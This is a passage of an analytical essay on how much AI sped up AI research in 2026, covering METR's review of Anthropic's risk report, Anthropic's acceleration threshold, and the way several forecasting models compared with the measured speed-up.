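| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering only | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, value of work in March 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

*My picture of the present in AI* gives an overall speed-up of about 1.15, which is close to the figure in the first row. The survey figure comes from METR (2026), published in May. Respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work, but their median estimate was that they worked three times as fast. The two estimates differ because people can use AI for work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

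The last row deserves little weight because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra finds it striking that the figure is so close to her own calculation, but employees who overestimate how much AI helps them would also give a high number.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This gain comes from coding ability alone. People still have to decide which results are worth pursuing and wait for each experiment's training run.

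### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines its threshold for AI-accelerated research by the pace of progress instead of FLOP. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company must observe or expect capability improvements at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

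The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Based on rough rates from Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's recent progress is 1.8 times its own earlier pace but about 1.5 times the field's earlier pace. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a comparison with its fastest sustained rate would give a smaller speed-up than METR's figure.

Anthropic's early assessments relied on surveys of its staff. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

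In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

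METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

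*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed within days. The company first wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

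As Zinner notes, the last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. The 10 November determination is partly a forecast, so it does not independently confirm that research had already doubled in speed. But Anthropic has information about future models that outsiders lack. It also had some commercial reason to be cautious about announcing the threshold, which makes the admission more credible.

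### What happened to the forecasts

AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on the same day. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). This estimate put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

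They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by several methods.

| Method | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growing uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
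| Keep only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only one of the two dates in the first row allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The first method does not assume any further research speed-up from AI, so the faster pace alone is enough to bring the date into 2027. The full model gives an earlier date because it includes further automation. Its selected runs also tend to be ones in which AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026.

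The model's forecast becomes later when its runs are also limited to those with a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because these runs show slower growth than the others. The forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do virtually every task better than top human experts.

Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong inputs or faults in their model's structure caused the miss, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that they misjudged coding by AI systems close to an Automated Coder. This is a likely source of the error, because in December 2025 they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helps before it fully automates coding. METR had criticised Anthropic for underestimating the same period.

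Their revision relies too heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, and AI again accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.2-fold. Someone who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance should also want strong evidence before accepting it. To raise that probability even to 50%, the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not. METR's evidence may be that strong, but most of the details that would make it so are redacted from its report.

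Another weakness of filtering the model this way is that it keeps only the most extreme runs, the few that reached 1.7 by November. If the model failed because its structure was wrong, those runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027.

METR's result surprised some people, but Mowshowitz thought it matched what AI companies had been saying. He noted that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold during the year.

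### Well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade, a narrower range of work than AI research as a whole. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

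This is a serious problem for extrapolating from the index to a Superhuman AI Researcher. If AI's judgement about what to study improves more slowly than its coding, people will still have to make those decisions, which will increasingly limit the pace of research as AI speeds up everything else.

The gap is a weaker objection to the speed-up that METR measured, because AI can speed up research by doing only the well-specified part, and much of the work of testing an idea is programming. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered the shortage of good judgement.

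### How the rival views fared

Davidson's brain-based model correctly included a large speed-up before full automation, but placed it at too high a level of compute. He expected AI to raise research output at least 1.7-fold at 10^32 effective FLOP. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it was only a few times 10^29 by late 2026. By Cotra's formula, METR's estimate implies that AI had already sped up software research about 2.2-fold. The speed-up therefore came at two to three orders of magnitude less compute than he expected, or two to three years early at that growth rate.

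Kwa's eight-parameter model also predicts a smaller speed-up. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it would rise about 8.5-fold between January and November 2026. With inputs near the middle of his ranges, AI would then make labour about 2.3 times as productive, but labour has so little weight in his model that overall progress would speed up only about 1.1-fold. The fastest automation, highest starting share of automated tasks and largest role for labour in his ranges give a speed-up of about 1.5-fold. If AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, at least one of his ranges is too narrow.

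Training compute did not grow unusually fast during the speed-up, so the people who expected better algorithms to make FLOP totals obsolete were the most accurate about what caused it. This is evidence against thresholds set in physical FLOP, but not against thresholds set in effective compute. However, the forecasters who used effective compute predicted the wrong pace.

Whether the speed-up counts against the view that experiment compute sets the pace depends on how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew, and Anthropic has not published those figures. If it grew at its usual rate, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 would suggest that labour can replace compute more easily than an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 implies. With that elasticity and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace of software research, and overall progress would speed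 up no more than 1.6-fold if software supplies 60% of it. If experiment compute grew much faster than before, as Tadepalli argues it would, a low elasticity remains possible, and the additional chips explain a large part of the acceleration.

Only capability measures showed the change. FLOP counts and the launch dates of public models would have missed it. But the same capability index shows an acceleration by a factor of 1.1, 1.4 or 1.9, depending on whose models an analyst includes and whether unreleased ones count. A regulator who set a limit at twice the old pace would have to make those choices before knowing whether a company had crossed it.
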